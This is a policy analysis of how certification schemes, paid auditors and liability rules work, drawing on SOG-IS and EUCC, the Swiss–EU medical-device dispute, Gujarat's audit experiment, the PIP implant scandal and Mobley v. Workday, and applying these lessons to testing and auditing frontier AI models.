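European governments were able to accept certificates at higher assurance levels by keeping the group small. Only EU and European Free Trade Association countries could join their agreement, SOG-IS. Certifiers had to prove extra competence for each type of product, and members developed shared guidance on methods of attack. The agreement excluded purely commercial certifiers because it relied on trust between government bodies. A country could still reject another member's certificate for a product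 that would protect classified information.

The EU has since replaced some of that trust with shared law. Its new certification scheme, the EUCC, builds on the SOG-IS agreement, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex. The old national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, and atsec, a private company, can now issue EUCC certificates at the "high" level. EU countries can make this change more easily than the United States and China because they share a legislature and courts.

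Rival countries can belong to the same arrangement. India issues certificates under the CCRA and Pakistan accepts them, though presumably neither would rely on the other's assurances to protect military secrets. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts them, and an official told Anderson that it gives each one "precisely the weight it deserves".

Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, counted the growing militarisation of cyberspace among the scheme's main problems. This problem is worse for AI testing. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need questions whose correct answers are dangerous and a version of the model with few safeguards. Britain might share those questions with the United States but is very unlikely to share them with China. A government that cannot see the questions cannot judge how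 hard the test was. The most likely outcome for AI therefore resembles the pattern in the table above, with many countries accepting shallow tests and a few allies accepting deeper ones.

### Switzerland on 26 May 2021

Switzerland and the EU have had a mutual recognition agreement since June 2002, and it used to cover medical devices. On 26 May 2021 the EU began to apply a stricter law on devices. Switzerland's matching rules took effect the same day, as Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021) explains. To keep devices covered, the two sides only had to update the agreement to include the new laws.

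The European Commission did not go ahead with the update. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, attributes this in *Procurement of medical devices in health institutions* to a lack of progress on a much broader agreement between Switzerland and the EU. According to Casus Consulting, the Swiss government ended the broader talks that same day, partly over wage protection and state aid, which have nothing to do with the safety of medical devices.

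Suppose a company in Bern makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. The EU no longer accepted the pump's certificate if a Swiss certifier had issued it. A certificate from a German certifier remained valid, but the company had to appoint a representative in the EU (Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update*, 2021). For a new pump, the company would need a certifier in the EU, because the European Commission (2021) now treated Swiss companies like those of any other country outside the EU.

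The company also had to put the representative's details on its labels. Mondaq's *Trends and Developments* notes that the representative is jointly liable for defective devices under EU law. It will therefore charge for taking on that risk as well as for providing an address. Requiring a representative has some value for patients, since a person injured in Spain can sue someone inside the EU.

Switzerland still admitted devices certified in the EU, rather than retaliating, to avoid disrupting its own supply, according to GMP Publishing. But it required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative and companies in the supply chain to register with the Swiss regulator. Recognition is now one-way, and companies on both sides have extra paperwork.

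Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, estimated the initial cost to Swiss companies at 114 million francs and the continuing cost at 75 million francs a year. Their exports to the EU were worth about 5.2 billion francs a year, so the continuing cost was

$$\frac{75}{5{,}200} \approx 1.4\%$$

of exports, similar to a small tariff. The association was campaigning to restore the agreement, which gave it a reason to choose high figures. Still, an average of 1.4% could hide a much heavier burden on small companies. If a representative charged 20,000 francs a year, a company exporting 1 million francs' worth of devices would lose 2% of those sales, while one exporting 100 million would lose 0.02%.

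The case is unusually informative because Swiss and European safety rules remained closely aligned. The extra requirements came from the loss of recognition, and better Swiss rules could not have prevented them. Export figures are harder to interpret because the EU's stricter law took effect for all manufacturers on the day recognition ended, during a pandemic.

In November 2022 the Swiss parliament, worried about supply, instructed the government to admit medical devices approved under non-European systems, such as that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

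Switzerland and the EU have not restored mutual recognition for medical devices. Swissmedic's *Mutual Recognition Agreements* still describes the chapter on medical devices as valid only until May 2022, when the EU's new law on diagnostic tests took effect. In December 2024 Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a package that would update the agreement, but the package needs approval in Switzerland and does not appear to have taken effect.

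### American and European inspectors

The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six sectors, including medical devices and drug factories. The device annex allowed European certifiers to examine certain devices against American rules, and the FDA would normally accept their reports. American assessors could likewise examine devices against EU rules. The two sides set aside three years to build confidence in each other's assessors, but the annex never came into operation.

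The annex on drug factories also stalled, until the two sides replaced it in 2017. The FDA and European inspectorates now rely on each other's inspections of factories in their own territory. The FDA assessed the European inspectorates country by country, accepting the first eight in November 2017 and the last of the 28 in July 2019.

Both annexes involved the same governments and the same American regulator. But under the device annex, the FDA was to rely on private certifiers, chosen and paid by manufacturers, who would have to apply unfamiliar American rules. The factory agreement relies on government inspectors, and the two sides already had similar rules for making drugs. It also covers less, since an American inspector's report shows whether a factory in New Jersey follows good manufacturing practice, but the European authorities still decide for themselves whether to approve the drug.

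Two examples cannot show which of these differences mattered most. For AI, they suggest that governments start by recognizing each other's assessments on one narrow question, such as whether a developer's computers are secure enough to protect a model from theft. Each government could still decide for itself whether to allow the model on the market.

### What happens to outsiders

*Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) estimates how such agreements affect trade, using a dataset built to track trade over time and the type of agreement that applied in each industry. It finds that agreements on standards increased trade between members, but not necessarily with the rest of the world. Among developed countries, mutual recognition had a larger effect than harmonisation, in which members adopt a common standard. Governments may sign agreements in industries where trade is already growing,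 so the agreements may not have caused all of the measured increase.

Harmonisation can hurt outsiders, especially if the common standard is stricter than the old ones. An early draft of *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) found that rich countries outside an agreement exported more to its members, while developing countries outside it exported less. The draft suggested that stricter standards are more expensive for companies in developing countries to meet. The published abstract says only that harmonisation "may reduce" outsiders' exports. Mattoo later noted that an influential earlier model had assumed identical countries with identical compliance costs, which would have hidden this difference between rich and developing countries.

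Mutual recognition was generally better for trade, unless the agreement had restrictive rules of origin, which limit it to products made in member countries. Suppose Japan and the EU each require a test that costs €250,000, and then agree to accept each other's results. If the agreement covers products made anywhere, a Japanese manufacturer and a Vietnamese one each save €250,000. If it covers only products made in Japan or the EU, the Japanese manufacturer pays €250,000 to enter both markets and the Vietnamese one still pays €500,000. The Vietnamese company's costs have not risen, but it is now at a disadvantage.

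Rules of origin would be hard to apply to AI. A Canadian company might adapt a Chinese model on servers in Ireland, and officials would have to decide where the result was made. An agreement that accepted tests regardless of a model's origin would avoid this problem and do less harm to outsiders.

### Whether AI testing is ready

These cases suggest that recognition works best when test methods are stable, the rules on both sides are similar, governments trust the assessors, and the product stays the same after testing. The Swiss case suggests that governments must also want recognition to continue. AI testing currently only partly meets these conditions.

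Stable methods are probably the hardest to achieve. Suppose laboratories in London and Tokyo test whether a model can break into a computer network, and the model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. London gives it one attempt and reports a success rate of 20%. Tokyo gives it ten and counts any success. If the attempts are independent, Tokyo will report

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

Both laboratories have measured the same model correctly, but a regulator that set its limit at 50% would reach opposite decisions depending on which report it read. The laboratories could agree fairly easily on the number of attempts, but they would also have to agree on the tools the model may use, the time it gets and how much help the testers give it, and revise these terms as models improve. A collaborative profile specifies similar details for firewalls, which change less.

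Some documentation rules for developers are already similar. The EU's code of practice and California's law both call for a safety framework, so one government might accept the other's check that a developer follows its framework. There is much less agreement on which test results should stop a release. Governments can accept foreign tests without having similar rules, but the failed device annex shows that this is hard to do.

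Trust in assessors is weak too, because nobody accredits the outside evaluators of frontier models. Shadow certification would be worth copying here, and could also help the EU reach the agreements on foreign assessors that Article 39 of the AI Act requires. British and Japanese officials could observe an American laboratory as it tested a model, then repeat some of the tests to see whether they got the same results. Matching results would give them better evidence than an accreditation certificate.

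Certification needs a product that stays the same, which causes trouble even for ordinary software. In October 2023 an American laboratory searched two of Ivanti's network security products for known flaws, and it finished its reports that December. In January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws that attackers could use to steal passwords and enter networks. The laboratory did limited retesting on 6 February, after Ivanti had issued patches, but two days later Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw. NIAP officials did not know about it and certified both products on 23 February, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General.

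The inspectors told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, but both products were still on its list in July 2025. Officials said they had no policy allowing them to remove a product when new flaws appeared. Under the CCRA, other countries could have relied on the same certificates. Certificates normally stay on the international list for five years, during which a product patched monthly would change about 60 times.

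Europe's scheme separates major updates from minor ones, which have a limited effect on what the certificate claims about the product, according to an EU rule on EUR-Lex. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because a few words of instructions can change how a model behaves. In July 2025, xAI blamed new instructions rather than the underlying model for a burst of antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. A certifier that looked only at the size of that change could easily have called it minor.

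Models that anyone can download are easier to certify in this respect because each version is a fixed set of files. Laboratories in two countries can compare a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm that they tested the same version. A certificate could cover only that version, so it would not apply to a copy that a user had retrained. For a hosted chatbot, a foreign regulator would need the developer to report every change to the model, its instructions and its tools, and would need a way to check that the reports were complete.

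## Audits paid for by the audited firm: Gujarat and the PIP implants

Firewall makers and companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their own assessors. Private auditing works this way almost everywhere. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited firm did not hire its auditor directly (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). An auditor who finds a serious fault therefore gives the firm a reason to hire someone else next year. Buyers can't easily correct this, because the certificate looks the same however strict the audit was.

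### How a strict assessor loses customers

Suppose 20 companies each need a certificate every year. A strict assessor and a lenient one have ten customers each, and both charge €100,000 per certificate. The strict assessor spends €70,000 on a careful audit, while the lenient one skips some tests and spends €40,000. Four of each assessor's customers have a fault that would cost €500,000 to fix.

In the first year the strict assessor earns €300,000 and the lenient one €600,000. The strict assessor finds faults at four companies, and those four switch to the lenient one. The lenient assessor then cuts its price to €90,000, and the six sound companies switch too, since their own buyers can't tell the certificates apart. The lenient assessor now earns €1 million. The strict one could match its prices, but would lose money below €70,000.

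Liability could reverse this. The lenient assessor has certified eight faulty products. If each has a 10% chance of causing harm in a given year, and the assessor has to pay €2 million when one does, its expected bill is

$$8 \times 0.1 \times €2\ \text{million} = €1.6\ \text{million},$$

which is more than it earns. But if injured people win only one case in ten, the bill falls to €160,000 and leniency pays again.

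An accreditation body could also shut down the lenient assessor, and buyers who knew its reputation could refuse its certificates. Both remedies require someone to find out how good the audits are, usually by repeating some of them.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Researchers did that in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

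Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 plants in the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

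1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

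Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect this. The approximate percentages below are calculated from the estimates for that final season.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
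| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors had been inventing readings that were low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious. They reported particulate air pollution just below the limit at 73% of plants. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% over the limit.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely closed a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it often cut off electricity or threatened closure when readings exceeded ten times the limit, so honest reports put the worst offenders at the greatest risk of punishment. The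 size of the average fall also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks each contributed. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy mattered, since reported pollution jumped when this began in the second year, but nobody randomised that change and something else could have caused the jump. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

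Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor could take the money and still write a false report. Repeat checks alone might also fall short if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though the cost figure omits some of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

Gujarat kept the central idea. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants pay them a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. So a government can stop firms from choosing their own auditors, at least when the firms are local and the regulator already has power over them.

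### A million implants with a CE mark

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) became the world's third-largest supplier of breast implants and exported more than 80% of them, according to AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013). It needed the CE mark to sell them in Europe and chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design documents and certified the design in March 2004. The documents specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. TÜV did not test finished implants.

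PIP had begun using an unapproved gel in October 2002. It saved millions of euros by putting industrial-grade gel in 75% of its implants, according to AFP. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, recounts that PIP bought none of the approved gel, Nusil, in 2004 but made about 20,000 of the implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but left the Nusil figures intact, so anyone who compared the gel bought with the implants made would have seen the problem. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and missed the discrepancy.

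Employees hid the gel when they heard that an audit was coming. They always had time to do this because TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records.

French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide to an estimated 400,000 women, most of them in Latin America, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The European certificate probably reassured many buyers whose own governments never examined the implants.

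TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's defence that PIP deceived everyone, including health authorities, and that TÜV's job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the product. Criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV as well as the patients. But a certifier can be the victim of a fraud and still have been careless in not noticing it.

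### What a certifier owes to patients

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what medical device law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim compensation.

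This compromise is awkward because it can reward a certifier for not looking. Evidence of a fault triggers the duty to investigate, and a certifier that never opens the purchase records is less likely to find any.

The German appeal court had already found no fault, because TÜV had visited regularly and nothing had made it suspicious. Germany's federal civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017. In a later case, the court held that patients could not rely on TÜV's contract with PIP, but it left open a claim that TÜV had broken a law meant to protect them (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020).

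French courts ruled both ways on whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it, so hundreds of women had to repay their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence court became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

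In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been at fault. It accepted the EU court's rule but found the evidence that the German appeal court had not found. TÜV's auditors had inspected the purchasing department, so the missing gel should have alerted them, and a surprise visit would have revealed the rest of the fraud. The judges still sent the question of compensation to another court. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that two more French rulings in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable.

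Patients turned to TÜV partly because PIP had gone bankrupt. One French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 400,000 women received that much, the bill would be about €6.6 billion. By October 2018 TÜV had paid €5.7 million to the women in one French case, its lawyer told the Jersey Evening Post. Liability in the billions would give any certifier a strong reason to work carefully, but that reason is much weaker when the bill may arrive 15 years late and only in some countries.

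### Stricter rules and longer queues

The European Commission first issued a recommendation with practical instructions for notified bodies on surprise audits, noting that there was no established practice. A 2017 EU law on medical devices then required surprise audits at least once every five years and made notified bodies test samples. It also limits how long one lead auditor can stay with the same manufacturer. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one about earlier refusals. This makes it harder to shop around, though the manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body.

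Every notified body had to reapply for permission to work under the new law, and joint teams of national and Commission experts examined the applicants. About 80 bodies had certified devices around the time of the scandal, but by early 2023 only 36 had the new permission. Some of the rest were British and left with Brexit, but others had given up or were still waiting.

The queue grew quickly. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new law and received about 2,000 certificates, which commonly took more than a year to get. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. Higher-risk devices now had until the end of 2027, and many others until the end of 2028.

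A shortage of assessors gives them less reason to be lenient, because an assessor with a long waiting list can easily replace a lost customer. But large manufacturers can wait more easily than small ones, and a foreign start-up with one product may have nothing to sell while it waits. The same could happen under the AI Act with face recognition, which also needs notified bodies that may be scarce.

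### Who checks the AI auditors

Developers choose and pay their own auditors under all the main AI schemes. The schemes differ more in whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who can check the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experiment | A lottery | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The AI Office, which sees sample results and can have the model tested |
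| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | An accreditation body |
| Illinois law | The developer | Readers of the published, redacted report |
| White House accord | The developer | Nobody in particular |

The EU code comes closest to Gujarat's repeat checks, but only if the AI Office uses its power regularly. The code also has an independence test, which the accord lacks, so it would exclude some auditors the accord would allow. Accreditation bodies can watch an auditor at work and withdraw its accreditation, but they check competence and procedure more than whether each finding was right.

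Repeat checks should be easier for AI models than for factories, because a second laboratory can run the same test on the same saved version of a model, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. An audit of how a company makes decisions would be harder to repeat, because staff may remember the questions and improve their answers.

The PIP case suggests another low-cost check. An auditor could compare the computing power a developer has bought with the training runs it has declared. If the developer bought three times as much as its declared runs and other known uses required, the auditor should ask what the rest was for. As with the missing gel, the auditor doesn't need to understand the product deeply to do this.

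Random assignment is harder for AI because few firms can test a frontier model. Testers need specialists in subjects such as virology and hacking, secure premises, and a version of the model with its safeguards removed. They also compete for staff with the developers they examine. A lottery among three qualified firms would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient, but each firm might have to learn several companies' systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's business takes time to learn, and this would suit AI.

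Having few clients also makes testers more dependent on each one. A testing firm with five clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, while an accounting firm with a thousand loses very little. A shortage of assessors protects those who assess medical devices, because a manufacturer can't sell an implant without one. A shortage gives AI testers less power, because the EU code still lets a developer release its model if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

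Evidence on the AI audit market itself is limited. Published estimates describe what an audit should cost, but developers rarely disclose what they pay. If prices become public, a fee far below the cost of the work would be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. Even an unpaid auditor can have a conflict of interest if it relies on the developer for access. METR depended on free access from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to help with the next one.

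### Whether reputation is enough

Some people expect reputation to solve much of this problem. A frontier developer has far more to lose than a textile plant, and it sells to banks and governments that would notice a scandal. Many outsiders also test its public models, while the women with PIP implants had no way to test the gel. If an auditor certified that a chatbot would not help with cyberattacks, thousands of users could try to prove the auditor wrong within days.

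Gujarat offers some support for this view. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion study, measured the accuracy of 17 auditors under the old system. A few were honest, and the more accurate ones seemed to earn more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors, the difference could easily be due to chance. Plants that used accurate auditors also faced fewer costly penalties. Cleaner plants may have hired them to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide.

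Reputation kept some honest auditors in business, but 15 of the 17 still reported less pollution than the colleges found, even though the head of the regulator said it knew the good auditors from the bad. PIP cheated despite having a worldwide business to lose. Credit rating agencies also depend on their reputations, and Duflo and colleagues take recent American experience as a sign that even a market with a few large, well-known firms needs oversight.

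Repeated outside testing is the stronger part of the argument, because it does what the engineering colleges did. It works for faults that show up in a public chatbot's answers. But outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, or find out whether the developer's computers are secure enough to prevent theft. To check those things, customers and governments have to rely on an auditor whom the developer let in.

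## How liability is divided between developers and deployers

If an audit misses a fault, someone has to pay for the resulting harm. Suppose a retailer in Germany uses the Toronto company's tool, which runs on a frontier developer's model, to rank applicants for shop jobs. The tool marks down applicants over 50 for reasons unrelated to the work. Two hundred of them lose an average of €10,000, or €2 million in total.

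Any of the three companies could have prevented this. The developer trained a model that favours younger people's CVs, the vendor in Toronto did not test its tool on older applicants, and the retailer let the tool reject people before anyone had read their applications.

### What each company owes the next

Under the AI Act, the developer must give the vendor enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits and meet its own obligations, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must also document its methods for finding bias in that data, but only for the authorities. The vendor could argue that it needs this information too, because the Act requires it to check its own tool for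 bias.

A vendor that gets too little information from a developer can report it through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission keeps complaints confidential but requires the vendor to identify itself. A small company may hesitate to do that when its product depends on the developer. The channel also offers no compensation.

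The vendor signs the declaration of conformity for the whole tool, including a model it probably can't inspect. The Act therefore requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor will get. A large vendor might negotiate enough access to run its own bias tests, but a small one that accepts standard terms online is unlikely to get it.

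The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's duties. The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, give competent people the authority to oversee the tool, and monitor the results. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the tool's part in the decision, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from Austria's communications regulator, RTR.

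The retailer's duties begin on the same day as the vendor's, 2 December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes.

### How a retailer becomes a provider

The retailer can take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the retailer puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. A manager who pastes 300 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking may have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system. The retailer would then need the risk assessment, technical documentation and declaration that a specialist vendor normally prepares.

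The chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would normally have to help the retailer by handing over documentation, disclosing known failures and allowing tests. But the Act exempts a company that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the chatbot's terms could therefore leave the retailer with all the duties and no right to the maker's help. It is fair that a company should not have to prepare for a use it forbids, although the maker would still collect the retailer's subscription.

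Adapting the underlying model rarely moves the developer's duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes Commission guidance from July 2025 on when a vendor becomes the provider of a modified model. The guidance suggests a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose the vendor trains a model with 200 billion parameters on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{9} = 1.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

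If the original training took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the vendor has added 0.01% to that compute. Under the Act, the developer remains responsible for the model, and the vendor is responsible for the tool.

### What a certificate is worth in court

The vendor's declaration covers the tool as the vendor designed it, but not the cut-off score the retailer chose or the retailer's decision to skip human review. The AI Act gives the applicants no right to compensation, so they have to seek it under other laws.

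Under German equal-treatment law, applicants bring their claims against the retailer, as the employer. They normally have two months to claim, and those who would not have been hired even without the discrimination can recover at most three months' pay for the discrimination itself. Once applicants present facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer must prove that it did not discriminate. It could show the court the vendor's declaration, but the judge would still want to know why the tool ranked older people lower.

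A certificate is evidence of care that a court can weigh, but it is seldom a defence. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, treat bias testing as relevant to a claim, along with the quality and date of the tests and the employer's response to the results. Under these rules, a general certificate would do little to help an employer if nobody had tested the system for age bias. A recent test that found such bias would hurt the employer's case if it had kept using the system anyway.

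### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

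The directive would do very little for the rejected applicants. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It covers lost wages only if they result from one of these. An applicant who became clinically depressed after dozens of automated rejections might claim for treatment and lost earnings, but would have to show that the tool was unsafe and caused the illness. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves, so most of the €2 million falls outside the directive.

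The directive matters more for AI in physical products. Suppose the company in Bern that makes infusion pumps adds a frontier developer's model to calculate doses, and an error in the model gives a patient an overdose. The model would probably count as a component. If it made the pump defective, the patient could claim the whole loss from either company. The developer could escape liability by proving that the defect came from the pump's design or the pump maker's instructions. The pump's EU importer and the pump maker's representative would also be liable.

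Patients also get help with evidence. If a patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. A court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations, although the company can try to prove otherwise:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
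- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
- The technology makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

A company that follows the safety rules gets no presumption in its favour to match the one against a company that breaks them. It has a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but the AI Act's requirements are so general that complying with them will seldom cause one. Breaking the Act could therefore harm a company's case more than a certificate would help it.

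No contract can take these rights away from the patient. A pump maker that has paid the patient can try to recover the money from the developer under national law. The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company. It has no such provision for large developers, so national courts may have to decide whether a frontier developer's liability cap holds.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have come closer to covering the hiring case. It would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness with AI had caused harm, including discrimination in recruitment. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) notes that claimants can still use contract law and other forms of non-contractual liability. But a rejected applicant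 has no contract with the vendor or the developer, and the rules on these other forms of non-contractual liability vary between countries.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, job applicants are trying to hold the software vendor liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

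The legal theory against Workday, as Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, is that American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and that an employer that lets software screen applicants has delegated part of its hiring to the vendor. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on this basis, because the software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she views Workday's liability under that law as direct and not dependent on its customers' liability.

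No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

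Workday also makes the more basic argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a neutral practice that happens to harm older people. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. The age claim could therefore fail regardless of what the software did.

Chang thinks courts should ask how much weight the software carries in the hiring decision. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its tool rejects people or if recruiters almost never overrule the tool's recommendations, but not if it only supplies a database. The test is sensible, but it probably would not cover the frontier developer, which has no dealings with the retailer and does not know what job is on offer. Chang explicitly excludes developers that publish a model for employers to run themselves, because the employer has delegated nothing to them.

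If Mobley wins, more of the loss could therefore move from employers to vendors without reaching the companies that train the models. Employers would still be at risk, and SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of further claims against them and disputes over who must reimburse whom. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

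### The €60,000 cap

Contracts determine how companies share a loss after one of them has paid. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic promises to cover its customers against intellectual property claims, but not against discrimination claims. Customers have to judge whether the model's output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it.

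OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar liability cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also requires the customer to cover third-party claims against OpenAI related to the customer's application, and the cap does not apply to this obligation. OpenAI may have changed some of these terms, but ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* shows that its business terms still excluded indirect losses in 2026. ConductAtlas found such exclusions at 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks (83%).

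Suppose that over the past year the vendor paid the developer €60,000 for access to the model, and the retailer paid the vendor €100,000 for the tool. Both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. The table covers the case where the model caused the problem and each company recovers as much as its contract allows.

| Whom the applicants sue successfully | Retailer pays | Vendor pays | Developer pays |
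|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | €1.9 million | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Vendor | €0 | €1.94 million | €60,000 |
| Developer, if the vendor has promised to cover it | €0 | €2 million | €0 |
| Developer, without such a promise | €0 | €0 | €2 million |

The developer pays at most 3% of the loss unless the applicants sue it directly and it has no promise from the vendor. The vendor probably won't recover even the €60,000, because it would first have to show that the developer broke the contract. That is hard under Anthropic's terms, which provide the model "as is", though OpenAI does promise that its services will match their documentation. The developer could also argue that compensation for rejected applicants is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes.

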